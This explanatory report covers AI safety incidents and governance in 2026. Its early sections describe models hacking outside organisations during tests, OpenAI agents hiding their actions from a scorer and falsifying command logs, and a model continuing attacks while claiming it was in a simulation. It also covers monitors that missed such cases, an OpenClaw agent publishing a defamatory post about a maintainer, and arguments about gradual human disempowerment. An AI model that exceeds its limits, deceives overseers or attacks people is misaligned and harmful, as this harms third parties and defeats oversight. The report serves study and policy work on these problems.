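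Meta disclosed its own incident on 5 August. In a statement carried by CTV News, it said that a configuration error by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another organisation's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it changed the other company's internal systems. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* reported Irregular's reply that the model had not escaped from a sandbox or done anything sophisticated. Meta had not named the affected company or said whether the model exposed any data, so the case is weak evidence about the model's behaviour.

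### Badly configured tests, or a warning about the models?

Anthropic at first mainly blamed the tests. In July it called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). A model told that it is in a simulation has some reason to treat everything it encounters as part of the exercise. If Irregular had closed the connection, none of Anthropic's incidents would have happened, and probably none of Meta's.

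The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from OpenAI. After the incident, its researchers built a test of how often a model attacks computer systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. They compared the bare settings of an internal test with those of a finished product, which include instructions to stay within bounds. The product settings could cut the attacks more than a hundredfold. Most people use AI models with product settings of this kind.

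The finding is encouraging, but OpenAI described the experiments as preliminary and reported the reduction the settings can achieve, not the average. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company launches tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI did in July. It would still have left seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials that the others then used.

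In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew its July reading in a fuller assessment, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. It now thinks the models have two faults. They interpret evidence in whatever way allows them to continue the task (biased reasoning), and they are willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task (recklessness).

The researchers reached this view partly by restarting Mythos 5 from various points in its run and changing the evidence in front of it. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. When the researchers showed it single pieces of evidence from the run on their own, it was much more likely to recognise them as signs of a real system. They also restarted the research model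 that had stopped on its own, and in most of the new runs it continued the attack. Anthropic had cited that model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism in July, but the new runs suggest the decision may have been luck.

Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of trials, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how they would act on the real internet.

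Faulty configuration is a good explanation of how Anthropic's and Meta's models reached real companies. It does not explain why OpenAI's agents got past limits the company had deliberately set, or why many joined an attack after writing that it was wrong. It also does not fully explain AISI's case, because in some runs agents went beyond the task even though they had the instructions they needed to solve it as intended. Those cases are a warning about the models, but they are not evidence that the models have aims of their own, because in every case the agents were pursuing their assigned task or a way to cheat at it.

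Better settings would still have prevented most of the harm, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for limits and monitoring around a model. But companies have to apply those measures to their internal tests too, where the most capable models run with the fewest safeguards.

### New rules for watching and stopping tests

OpenAI also paused part of its training. It now requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. The most serious alerts go to staff on call at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

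The 30-minute rule may matter more than the monitoring. In June, the staff on call knew that agents were using an improvised message board and saw no need to stop them. Under the new rule, such an alert would have stopped the test if it counted as serious enough, because it was plainly not a false alarm. The drawback is that real hacking exercises will set off alarms, and staff will have to interrupt some harmless ones. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and rewarding them for stopping safely or reporting that a task is broken.

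Anthropic has built a program that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to break out of its environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers of Anthropic's unreleased models must check that the sandbox is closed and that each task has a solution. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements that may be false. AISI now requires a reason for giving agents internet access and is introducing live monitoring of its tests.

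Anthropic tested its new monitors on records of its incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Those that review the chain of thought afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's repeated, mistaken claim that it was in a simulation.

### Why the law did not require a report

Nearly everything the public knows about these incidents comes from organisations that chose to disclose them. California, New York and Illinois all require the developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. The legal researchers Arnold and Llerena argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the Hugging Face break-in probably fell outside this definition.

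Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues later showed that the agents had tried to hide it from at least the scorer, which strengthens the case that they used deception. It is still hard to show that a break-in with no injuries and limited losses raised the risk of catastrophe.

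California's emergency services office, which receives the reports, took the same view. One of its officials told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", the local news site Mission Local reported. The office added that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The state's attorney general has opened an investigation. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believes that his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. That bill would also have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down.

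When disclosure is voluntary, the company decides what outsiders may examine. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues access to more than a thousand transcripts, but their inquiry did not cover the company's safeguards or its response to the early warnings. Outsiders therefore rely on the company's own account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when.

It also leaves the company to decide whether to disclose anything. Over three months in 2026, OpenAI's agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German website for programmers, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026). The agents used the site as another message board. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reported on 4 September that company officials had known about this for weeks without making it public. OpenAI did submit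 an incident report to European Union regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026).

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events that reveal unexpected abilities or security failures, even if nobody was harmed and the model is not on the market. To limit the burden, they would let companies file a brief notice first and the details later, and would protect confidential information. OpenAI has itself asked California to strengthen the law, although one expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help the company by holding back its competitors. The gap in the law is still worth closing, but that possible advantage is a reason to look closely at how legislators draft the rules. Under Arnold and Llerena's proposal, OpenAI would probably have had to report the compromise that its staff discovered on 5 July,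 six days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

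## Self-hosted AI agents that no company can switch off

OpenAI was slow to stop its agents in July 2026, but it could stop them because they ran on its own systems. Many people now run agents on their own computers. The best-known program for this is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published under another name in November 2025. It is free and open-source, so anyone may copy, change and run it, and its makers cannot switch off the copies.

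### An agent on a home computer

OpenClaw is an ordinary program that turns a language model into an agent. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists what an owner needs: a computer that stays on (an old desktop is enough), a messaging account such as WhatsApp, and a key from a company that provides models. The key is a long password that lets the program send text to the company's model, and the company charges the owner for that use. In this arrangement, the model runs in the company's data centre, while the program and its files are on the owner's computer.

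The agent's memory is a set of text files. A language model does not remember earlier sessions, so the program gives it these files to read in each new one. One of them, SOUL.md, describes the agent's character and rules, and the agent may rewrite it.

The agent also works without being asked. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* explains that the program starts a turn every 30 minutes by default, in which the model can go through a checklist and act on it. The messages from these turns go to nobody unless the owner changes a setting. The agent's accounts determine what it can do in a turn. For example, it can send e-mail if it has a mailbox, and publish code and comments if it has an account on a code-sharing site.

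Owners gain an assistant that remembers earlier work and keeps working while they are away. Foroudian, in *OpenClaw open-source AI agent platform*, adds that owners depend less on central AI services and keep control of their data, although a model provider still receives any text its model processes. One agent might handle its owner's private messages and calendar while another answers a team's support questions. Journal du Net's *OpenClaw* (2026) considers ease of use the program's real strength, because a properly installed agent can set up the rest of its environment by itself.

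Nobody can count OpenClaw's users exactly because they do not have to register. The program spread across China in early 2026. Interesse's *China's Agentic AI Boom* attributes this to cheaper models, competition between cloud companies and demand from businesses. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, simplified installation and added security features, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a report by the network company Cloudflare that website requests from AI agents of all kinds had grown by more than 1,700 per cent.

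### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Coding agents had been flooding the project with poor contributions. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes a post in which Shambaugh wrote that the maintainers responded by requiring any new code to involve a human who could show that they understood it.

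In February 2026, an account named MJ Rathbun on the code-sharing site GitHub proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. The project had listed the task as suitable for newcomers. Shambaugh saw that the author was an AI agent and closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him (Willison, 2026). The post ran to about 1,100 words and accused Shambaugh of discrimination and hypocrisy. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reported that the agent later published an apology but left the original post online.

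Shambaugh then tried to find out who was behind it. Using the account's public records, he showed that the agent had been active day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. He published this evidence in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and asked the owner to come forward. Six days after the attack, the owner came forward anonymously. Nobody had traced the owner by then, and the search might have failed without that message. Shambaugh found a few clues to the owner's location but chose not to publish them.

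The owner described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, fix them and blog about its work, and had it create its own scheduled reminders. When the agent reported a comment, the owner usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

They also shared the agent's SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right, but also not to be an "asshole". The file contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards. The owner did not know when some of the more combative lines were added, so the agent may have written them itself.

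In his later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instructions, a 20 per cent chance that its owner ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was posing as an AI. The speed of the work and the invented facts suggest that a model wrote the text. The 59 hours of activity are weaker evidence of autonomy, because the owner could have sent a one-line order at any point and no outsider has the agent's full logs.

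That same week, the news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. This time, readers knew whom to complain to, the reporter apologised, and the site admitted the error within days.

### Who could have stopped it

The owner could have shut down the agent at any time. When the agent told them about the angry reactions, they answered that it "should act more professional" and left it running.

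A model provider can see the text that passes through its model and can cancel a customer's API key. Rathbun's owner switched between models from several companies, so that none of them saw everything the agent was doing. If one company had cancelled the owner's key, the owner could have kept running the agent on the others' models.

If the agent runs on a rented machine, the hosting company can turn the machine off, but it may not know what the program is doing. An agent on a home computer has no hosting company. Rathbun ran on a virtual machine, which could have been hosted by a company or on somebody's home computer.

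GitHub probably had more power over Rathbun than anyone except its owner, because the agent's code, comments and blog all went through its GitHub account. Closing the account would have ended the agent's activity there but not stopped the program, which could have started again on another site. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record, and asked the owner to shut the agent down. The account stopped being active soon afterwards.

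Only the owner could stop the whole agent. Each other party could take away only one thing it used, and the owner could replace most of those things.

### When the model is at home too

Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine what a model does. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without an API key, and no provider can cut off the agent, read its text or filter its requests. The person running the model can also train it further so that it refuses fewer requests. If the developer later discovers a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

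Shambaugh saw this limit at once. He welcomed the big AI companies' safeguards but wrote that they "won't help us with open-source models running on people's personal computers".

Some agents that run on downloadable weights can still be switched off, because the largest models need more memory than most home computers have. Many of their owners must therefore rent machines, and the hosting company can cut them off. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* reports that many Chinese experts find talk of runaway agents overstated because people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and permissions. But Rathbun damaged a man's reputation without needing money or a data centre.

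### Tying an agent to a person

Most proposals would therefore hold the owner accountable. That requires knowing whose agent did the harm, which is harder than identifying a car or a person. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that agents have no bodies and can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish. At a minimum, they ask for "thin" identification, which links each action to the person on whose behalf the agent acts, called its human principal.

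Hadfield and colleagues describe a design, developed at a workshop in August 2026, for tracing an agent to its owner. The owner registers the agent with an independent registry, which issues a *pairwise pseudonymous identifier*. In existing identity standards, "pairwise" means each site receives a different identifier, so sites cannot easily combine their records. Like a number plate, the identifier reveals nothing by itself, but the registry can use it to find the owner. The registry can also record which model the agent uses, what it may do and who authorised this.

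If GitHub had required such an identifier, Rathbun would have had to show one before posting. Shambaugh would still not have known the owner's name, but he could have gone to court instead of relying on the owner to write to him. If the court had agreed that the agent had harmed him, the registry would have had to disclose the name.

Logs would help to establish what the owner did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording every action, handoff and intermediate result, which the industry standard AIUC-1 already requires, and giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier. A full log could have settled whether Rathbun's owner ordered the attack. But an owner who keeps the only log can edit it, and OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own commands, so a copy should be kept where neither the owner nor the agent can reach it.

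Revocable credentials let somebody stop an agent as well as trace it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that cover only stated tasks, expire after a set time and cannot be passed on by the agent. A forgotten agent would then lose access when its credentials expired. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that revoking a session after a break-in may leave the agent's registration and other systems' trust in it intact, so somebody also has to remove the identity itself.

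*AI Identity* (2026) reports that only 21.9 per cent of organisations give AI agents their own identities, and 45.6 per cent let agents share keys. If five agents share a key, the key's usage record cannot show which of them acted, and revoking the key stops all five.

The last group of measures puts duties on the companies an agent depends on. Shambaugh wants platforms to enforce rules on identification and ownership. Hadfield and colleagues suggest requiring agents to provide more information before they open bank accounts or rent AI chips, and creating procedures for freezing the accounts of rogue agents. A law article summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) borrows from the rules for ships, aircraft and lorries, and adds a requirement for insurance or other proof of funds and a power to suspend an agent.

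That article is mainly about agents with no identifiable developer or deployer. It tests five legal doctrines of liability and concludes that all of them fail in such cases because there is nobody to hold liable. Argentina's president and legislators in Delaware have proposed letting agents run their own legal entities. But the article argues that personhood alone would provide neither assets to pay a victim nor a way to make the agent stop. Hadfield and colleagues add that owners might use personhood to shift their liability to the agent.

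### Privacy, evasion and open software

A registry of agents could reveal a lot about their owners, especially if one central body holds the data. People may also have to keep proving to websites that they are not agents. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge both risks. They propose collecting little data, letting each site decide how much to check, and storing sensitive details with a neutral third party that releases them only through legal process. This protects owners from the sites their agents visit, but less well from a careless registry or a government that can order the registry to open its files.

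Evasion is the more serious objection. An owner who plans to do harm will not register, and anyone can delete an identity check from open-source code. The best reply is that the site does the checking, as a bank does when it asks a new customer for a passport. That should work for bank accounts and rented chips. It works less well on a site where anyone can open an account, because an unregistered agent can pose as a person. Under the workshop's design, a site may also ignore identity when the stakes seem low, and few sites would have classed a comment on charting software as high-risk.

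Tighter controls on payments could also drive agents to cryptocurrency. Hadfield and colleagues suggest training models to refuse to use it without a person's approval, but the owner of a downloaded model could remove that refusal with further training. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, it was too early to judge whether identity schemes would work at scale.

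Strict rules could also remove the benefits of open agents. The law professor Goodman (2026) argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* that truly independent agents could help people find better deals, check facts and get past manipulative web pages, and so weaken the big platforms' hold. If the platforms decided which agents to admit, they could shut these out. Limiting the agents' powers makes them less useful too. Dania Durnas, a security writer whom Shambaugh quotes, said of OpenClaw that "it's only useful when it's dangerous".

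A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, is meant to protect both access and accountability. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), large platforms would have to let users send registered agents in their place. The agents' providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, and accept privacy and security duties. The scheme suits companies that sell agents as a service, but it is less clear who would register a free program that people run themselves.

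Checks that apply only to consequential actions seem the best compromise. They would leave hobbyists mostly alone and still make it harder for an untraceable agent to acquire money or computing power. They would do little to help the next person in Shambaugh's position unless sites like GitHub also asked for identifiers.

### The rules of 2026

China went furthest towards a register. On 8 May three government bodies issued policy opinions on agents, which Geopolitechs translated. The opinions call for work on registration platforms with digital identities for agents, and on traceable records of what agents do in key settings. Users are to keep the final decision over what their agents do. In sensitive sectors the authorities may require filing, testing and recalls, while everyday uses rely largely on self-assessment. Officials are only directed to "explore" registration, so the opinions do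 not yet oblige anyone to register an agent.

China's cybersecurity standards body had already drafted a guide to installing, configuring, using and removing agents of the OpenClaw type, according to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026). The consultation closed on 15 April, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents* (2026) listed the responses as still under review.

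*AI Identity* found in April that the United States had no federal law on the identity of AI systems, and that no technical standard anywhere covered the whole chain from a person to an agent and on to the agents it starts. In February, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary standards, was still asking how to identify an agent and how to issue and revoke its keys, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). NIST staff followed in October with a blog post, Booth and colleagues' *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

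Since 1 January 2026, California law AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan (2026) objects that the law assumes a single agent with a clear chain of people behind it, and wants legislators to require traceability before agents from several companies cause harm together. Even with one agent, the law helps only victims who can find somebody to sue. If it applied to Rathbun's owner, the owner could not argue that the agent had acted alone, but Shambaugh would first have to find out who the owner is.

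## Albania's AI minister and the gradual handover of decisions

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, his government's best-known AI system, would join his cabinet. Diella, named after the Albanian word for sun, was to take charge of public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services from private companies. A presidential decree names Rama as the person responsible for the system, whereas Scott Shambaugh had to wait for an anonymous owner to come forward. The government planned to hand decisions to Diella, so any loss of control here would be passive.

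### The announcement

Corruption has been among Albania's most persistent problems since communist rule ended in 1990, and the country hopes to join the European Union by 2030. Companies compete for state contracts in tenders, where a dishonest official can favour a friend or take a bribe. Dawn (2025) reported that Rama said Diella would decide all tenders and make them "100-percent corruption-free". According to Firstpost, ministries were to give up awarding contracts step by step, which would leave their officials with no contract decisions to take bribes for.

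The system was already eight months old. Microsoft and the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it, according to *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025), a briefing by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. The system began as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where citizens request official documents, and its avatar is a woman in traditional dress.

On 18 September Rama showed parliament a video in which the avatar said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Fortune (2025) reported that the government's programme still passed, with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber, while the opposition boycotted the vote. In October Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 assistants, one for each member of parliament from his Socialist Party.

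The constitutional claim in the video was doubtful. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found that the decree approving the new cabinet did not list Diella among its 16 members. The decree instead gave Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". DW explained that Article 100 of the constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, who can deliberate, vote and bear responsibility. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that Albanian law does not define how AI may operate in government or who answers for what it does. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* concluded that Diella was not really part of the government.

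The decree partly answers this objection by making a person accountable for the system. But that article leaves open whether a contract awarded by Diella would be valid, and whether a losing bidder could require Rama to explain a choice he had not made.

### What Diella has done

A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real role in decisions. Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, called it "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". The government had published nothing about Diella's training data, code or human supervisors. Rama has told critics that they misunderstand the system. In Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*, he said, "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!"

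The Albanian Government counted 972,000 interactions with Diella and 36,000 documents carrying its digital seal by September 2025. By November 2026 the totals had passed 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents, according to a video message from the avatar quoted in JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026). These figures cover Diella's work as an assistant on the public website and include no tender decisions. The latest version lets citizens describe what they need in ordinary language, then opens the right service and helps to prepare the document.

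On 17 November 2026, Rama presented a new system of centralised procurement. A central operator will buy on behalf of state institutions, and next year's budget will be the first to include the system. *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026), an Albanian news report, describes the system's use of AI to analyse risk and prepare documents. Diella will also manage a virtual file on each business, so that companies no longer have to collect papers for every bid. *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026), a report by the public broadcaster, said that a second assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella.

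Diella does not have the power to choose a winner in any of these accounts. In 14 months, its promised role had shrunk from making all decisions on tenders to analysing risk and handling paperwork. But risk analysis can still decide a tender in practice, because a busy official may reject a bid without looking further if the software marks it as suspicious.

### The investigation of the agency

Whoever runs the software could also influence such a rating. AKSHI operates the government's digital infrastructure, including Diella, according to Koha. In December 2025, Albania's special prosecutors accused AKSHI's director and deputy director of working with a criminal group to control the agency's tenders, Tirana Times (2025) reported. Both officials were placed under house arrest.

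IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises the allegations, drawing on the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. Prosecutors allege that officials rigged tenders in return for kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened his life to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property and cash. By mid-August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two officials and two company owners but indicted nobody. Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026) reports that a businessman whom prosecutors accuse of being a central figure in the group was arrested on 26 August,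 after being wanted for months.

*Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. The evidence so far supports a weaker claim, since Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders and the accusations remain unproven. But the case does expose a gap in Rama's reasoning. Software that picks the winners of tenders shifts the temptation from ministry officials to the people who maintain the software. The government says Diella's decisions will be auditable, but in August it had still not fully explained how the system would oversee tenders.

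### How people could lose influence without a rebellion

If Diella awarded every contract honestly and well, as Rama first promised, some researchers would still see a danger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over their societies even if no AI system rebels and nobody intends it.

Their argument starts from two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to function. A firm needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea needs somebody to believe it and pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues think that this need does more than deliberate steering to keep the systems serving people, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. If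 AI can do what people do, the systems will no longer need people.

In the economy, the handover begins with competition, because a firm that lets AI make decisions can act faster and more cheaply than one that has a person check each of them. AI systems can also be copied, and employers don't have to pay them a minimum wage or pay payroll taxes on them. As more firms automate, young people have less reason to train for the disappearing jobs, which makes it harder to return to human workers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. As automation reduces the share of income paid in wages, people have less to spend and so less influence over what firms produce.

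Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today, thanks to dividends or state payments, but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they cannot afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The early stages may not look alarming. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages grow at first and collapse only as automation nears completion.

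For the state, the closest precedent is a country whose government relies on oil revenue. That government does not need most citizens' taxes, so it can ignore their wishes, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government that taxed AI companies would be in a similar position. It might also need fewer police officers and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and fewer officials, who can object to an order or leak it. Elections could continue, and politicians would still sign the laws, but AI systems would draft, explain and carry them out. Citizens would find it hard to challenge rules they could not understand without AI help.

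Kulveit and colleagues make a less familiar argument about culture. They treat beliefs, customs and stories as things that spread from person to person. Harmful ones can spread too, but a belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with that community. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what circulates, a belief could keep spreading while the people exposed to it suffer. AI companions would add to this risk by taking over the roles of friends and advisers.

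The paper gives the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The example is minor, since Sydney did little harm and people still chose what spread, sharing the conversations because they found them entertaining.

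### How each loss speeds the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one social system to correct another would move the problem. If voters made the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, citizens would have money again, but they would depend on the state for it, and the state would depend on AI companies for its revenue. A government that later wanted to cut the payments would have little to fear from people who no longer paid taxes or had jobs to strike from. Similarly, a state that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain power over what they read.

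Losses can also spread directly. A company that saves money by automating can spend some of it on lobbying against limits on automation and on advertising that makes the change seem welcome. Weaker limits lead to more automation, which provides more money for lobbying. The same loop can run without AI, as it did for decades when the tobacco industry used its wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues likewise say that the links between economy, state and culture transmit influence of any kind, whether or not it is good for people.

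This is the most persuasive part of the paper because it explains why a remedy that works in one area may fail overall, but it does not establish how strong the loops are. Lobbying has limits. Tobacco companies, for example, eventually lost many of their battles over advertising and smoking in public.

### Objections and replies

People would still own the AI systems and elect the governments that regulate them. Shareholders could live on dividends, and people who lost their jobs could still vote. But owners could still lose power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its wealth. Those entrepreneurs were people too, so the example shows only that one group of owners can lose out to another. The argument about competition is stronger. Owners who insist on understanding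 what their AI managers do will fall behind owners who don't, and may end up with an income but little control.

The reply to the argument about voters is that a vote counts for more when the government also needs the voter's work, taxes or military service. Norway is a partial counterexample. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can outlast some of the government's dependence on citizens that helped to create them. However, Norwegians still provide all three, and no democracy has yet had a government that needs none of them.

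A harder objection is that people could ask their AI systems where the handover of decisions was leading. Kulveit and colleagues allow that each system may do what its user asks, and a well-aligned system would answer truthfully. It is not clear why billions of people with such advisers would end up in a future that almost none of them wanted. The paper's answer would have to be that people can foresee this outcome and still be unable to avoid it. For example, a manager whose assistant warns that automation will weaken everybody in 20 years must still match a rival's prices this year.

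That deals only with warnings, but aligned systems might also help people negotiate and enforce agreements to hold back together. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests, along with better tools for bargaining. They may be right that aligning individual systems is "not sufficient", but they do not show how far short it would fall.

Delegation can also be reversed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. They show a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition", although people have often organised against technologies that threatened them. People also react to what they expect, as when customers who fear a bank's failure rush to withdraw their money.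 Jedlička therefore thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives, and that the trend towards disempowerment could branch or reverse.

Jedlička's objection is a fair criticism of any forecast that simply extends current trends. It is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss whether people would notice and resist, and who believe intervention is still possible. They worry that resistance becomes harder with time. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and a ministry that has dismissed its procurement staff cannot quickly replace their experience. The objection is therefore stronger for the near future than for the late stage, which would do the lasting damage.

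### Attempts to measure and model the process

People may not notice each small step in a gradual change, so Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure it. For the economy, they would track AI's share of national output separately from capital's, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount of money that AI systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they would track how much widely read or watched material people still create. For the state, they would track AI's role in courts, policymaking and the security forces, along with the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it.

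Most of these are harder to count than they sound. An official who signs a recommendation after reading it closely leaves the same record as one who signs without reading. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. Legislation was growing more complex long before AI.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the economic part of the argument as a flowchart. In it, more capable AI comes into wide use and displaces people from paid work, and without pay they cannot meet basic needs. The paper classifies the risk as unintended and caused by many systems and actors together. It infers that much of the protection must come after AI is in use, through managing its integration into society and making sure that people's needs are met. The flowchart shows the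 order of events but cannot show how likely or how fast each step is.

Jedlička makes a related criticism of a more formal model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, which describes AI improving itself without limit. The model assumes "no external disruptions" apart from scarce resources, and so leaves out the political reaction that would decide the outcome. Estimates of how likely humanity is to gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result are personal judgements. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, put the chance at 50 per cent.

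### Handover or cover?

Albania fits the argument most closely in its motives for automating. Kulveit and colleagues say states have reason to automate partly because AI systems do not take bribes or build power bases of their own, and Rama's case for Diella is similar. The planned transfer was also gradual, and the government announced it before explaining who would supervise the result.

Albania has not handed decisions over to AI. According to Rama, Diella decides nothing, and the country still depends on its officials and taxpayers as much as it did before. Power is moving between groups of people, from separate ministries to a central purchasing operator. Melman's point that officials and managers make the decisions fits Albania in 2026 better than the theory of gradual disempowerment does. Human checks on power also worked without help from a machine, since prosecutors investigated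 AKSHI.

There is stronger evidence that Diella has served as cover, though more by diverting attention than by taking blame. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the avatar gave the opposition something to argue about other than the government's programme and legitimacy. The parliamentary session of 18 September supports his view. The Lowy Institute also reported a worry that politicians would use avatars as scapegoats for unpopular decisions. Rama would find that difficult because he has said "we decide for her" and a decree makes him responsible.

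The new purchasing system could change this. Officials who have told the public that the software is impartial will find it hard to overrule. The government could show who or what is making the decisions by publishing how often officials depart from the software's risk ratings, and why. If they almost never do, then whatever the decree says, the software will in effect be deciding those cases.

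## The European rule that a person must oversee high-risk AI

Officials in Albania, which hopes to join the European Union, may soon have to decide whether to overrule software that rates tenders for risk. For situations like this, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them. The rule relies on people noticing when a system is wrong. In experiments they often fail to notice, although some working conditions improve their chances.

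### Which systems the rule covers, and from when

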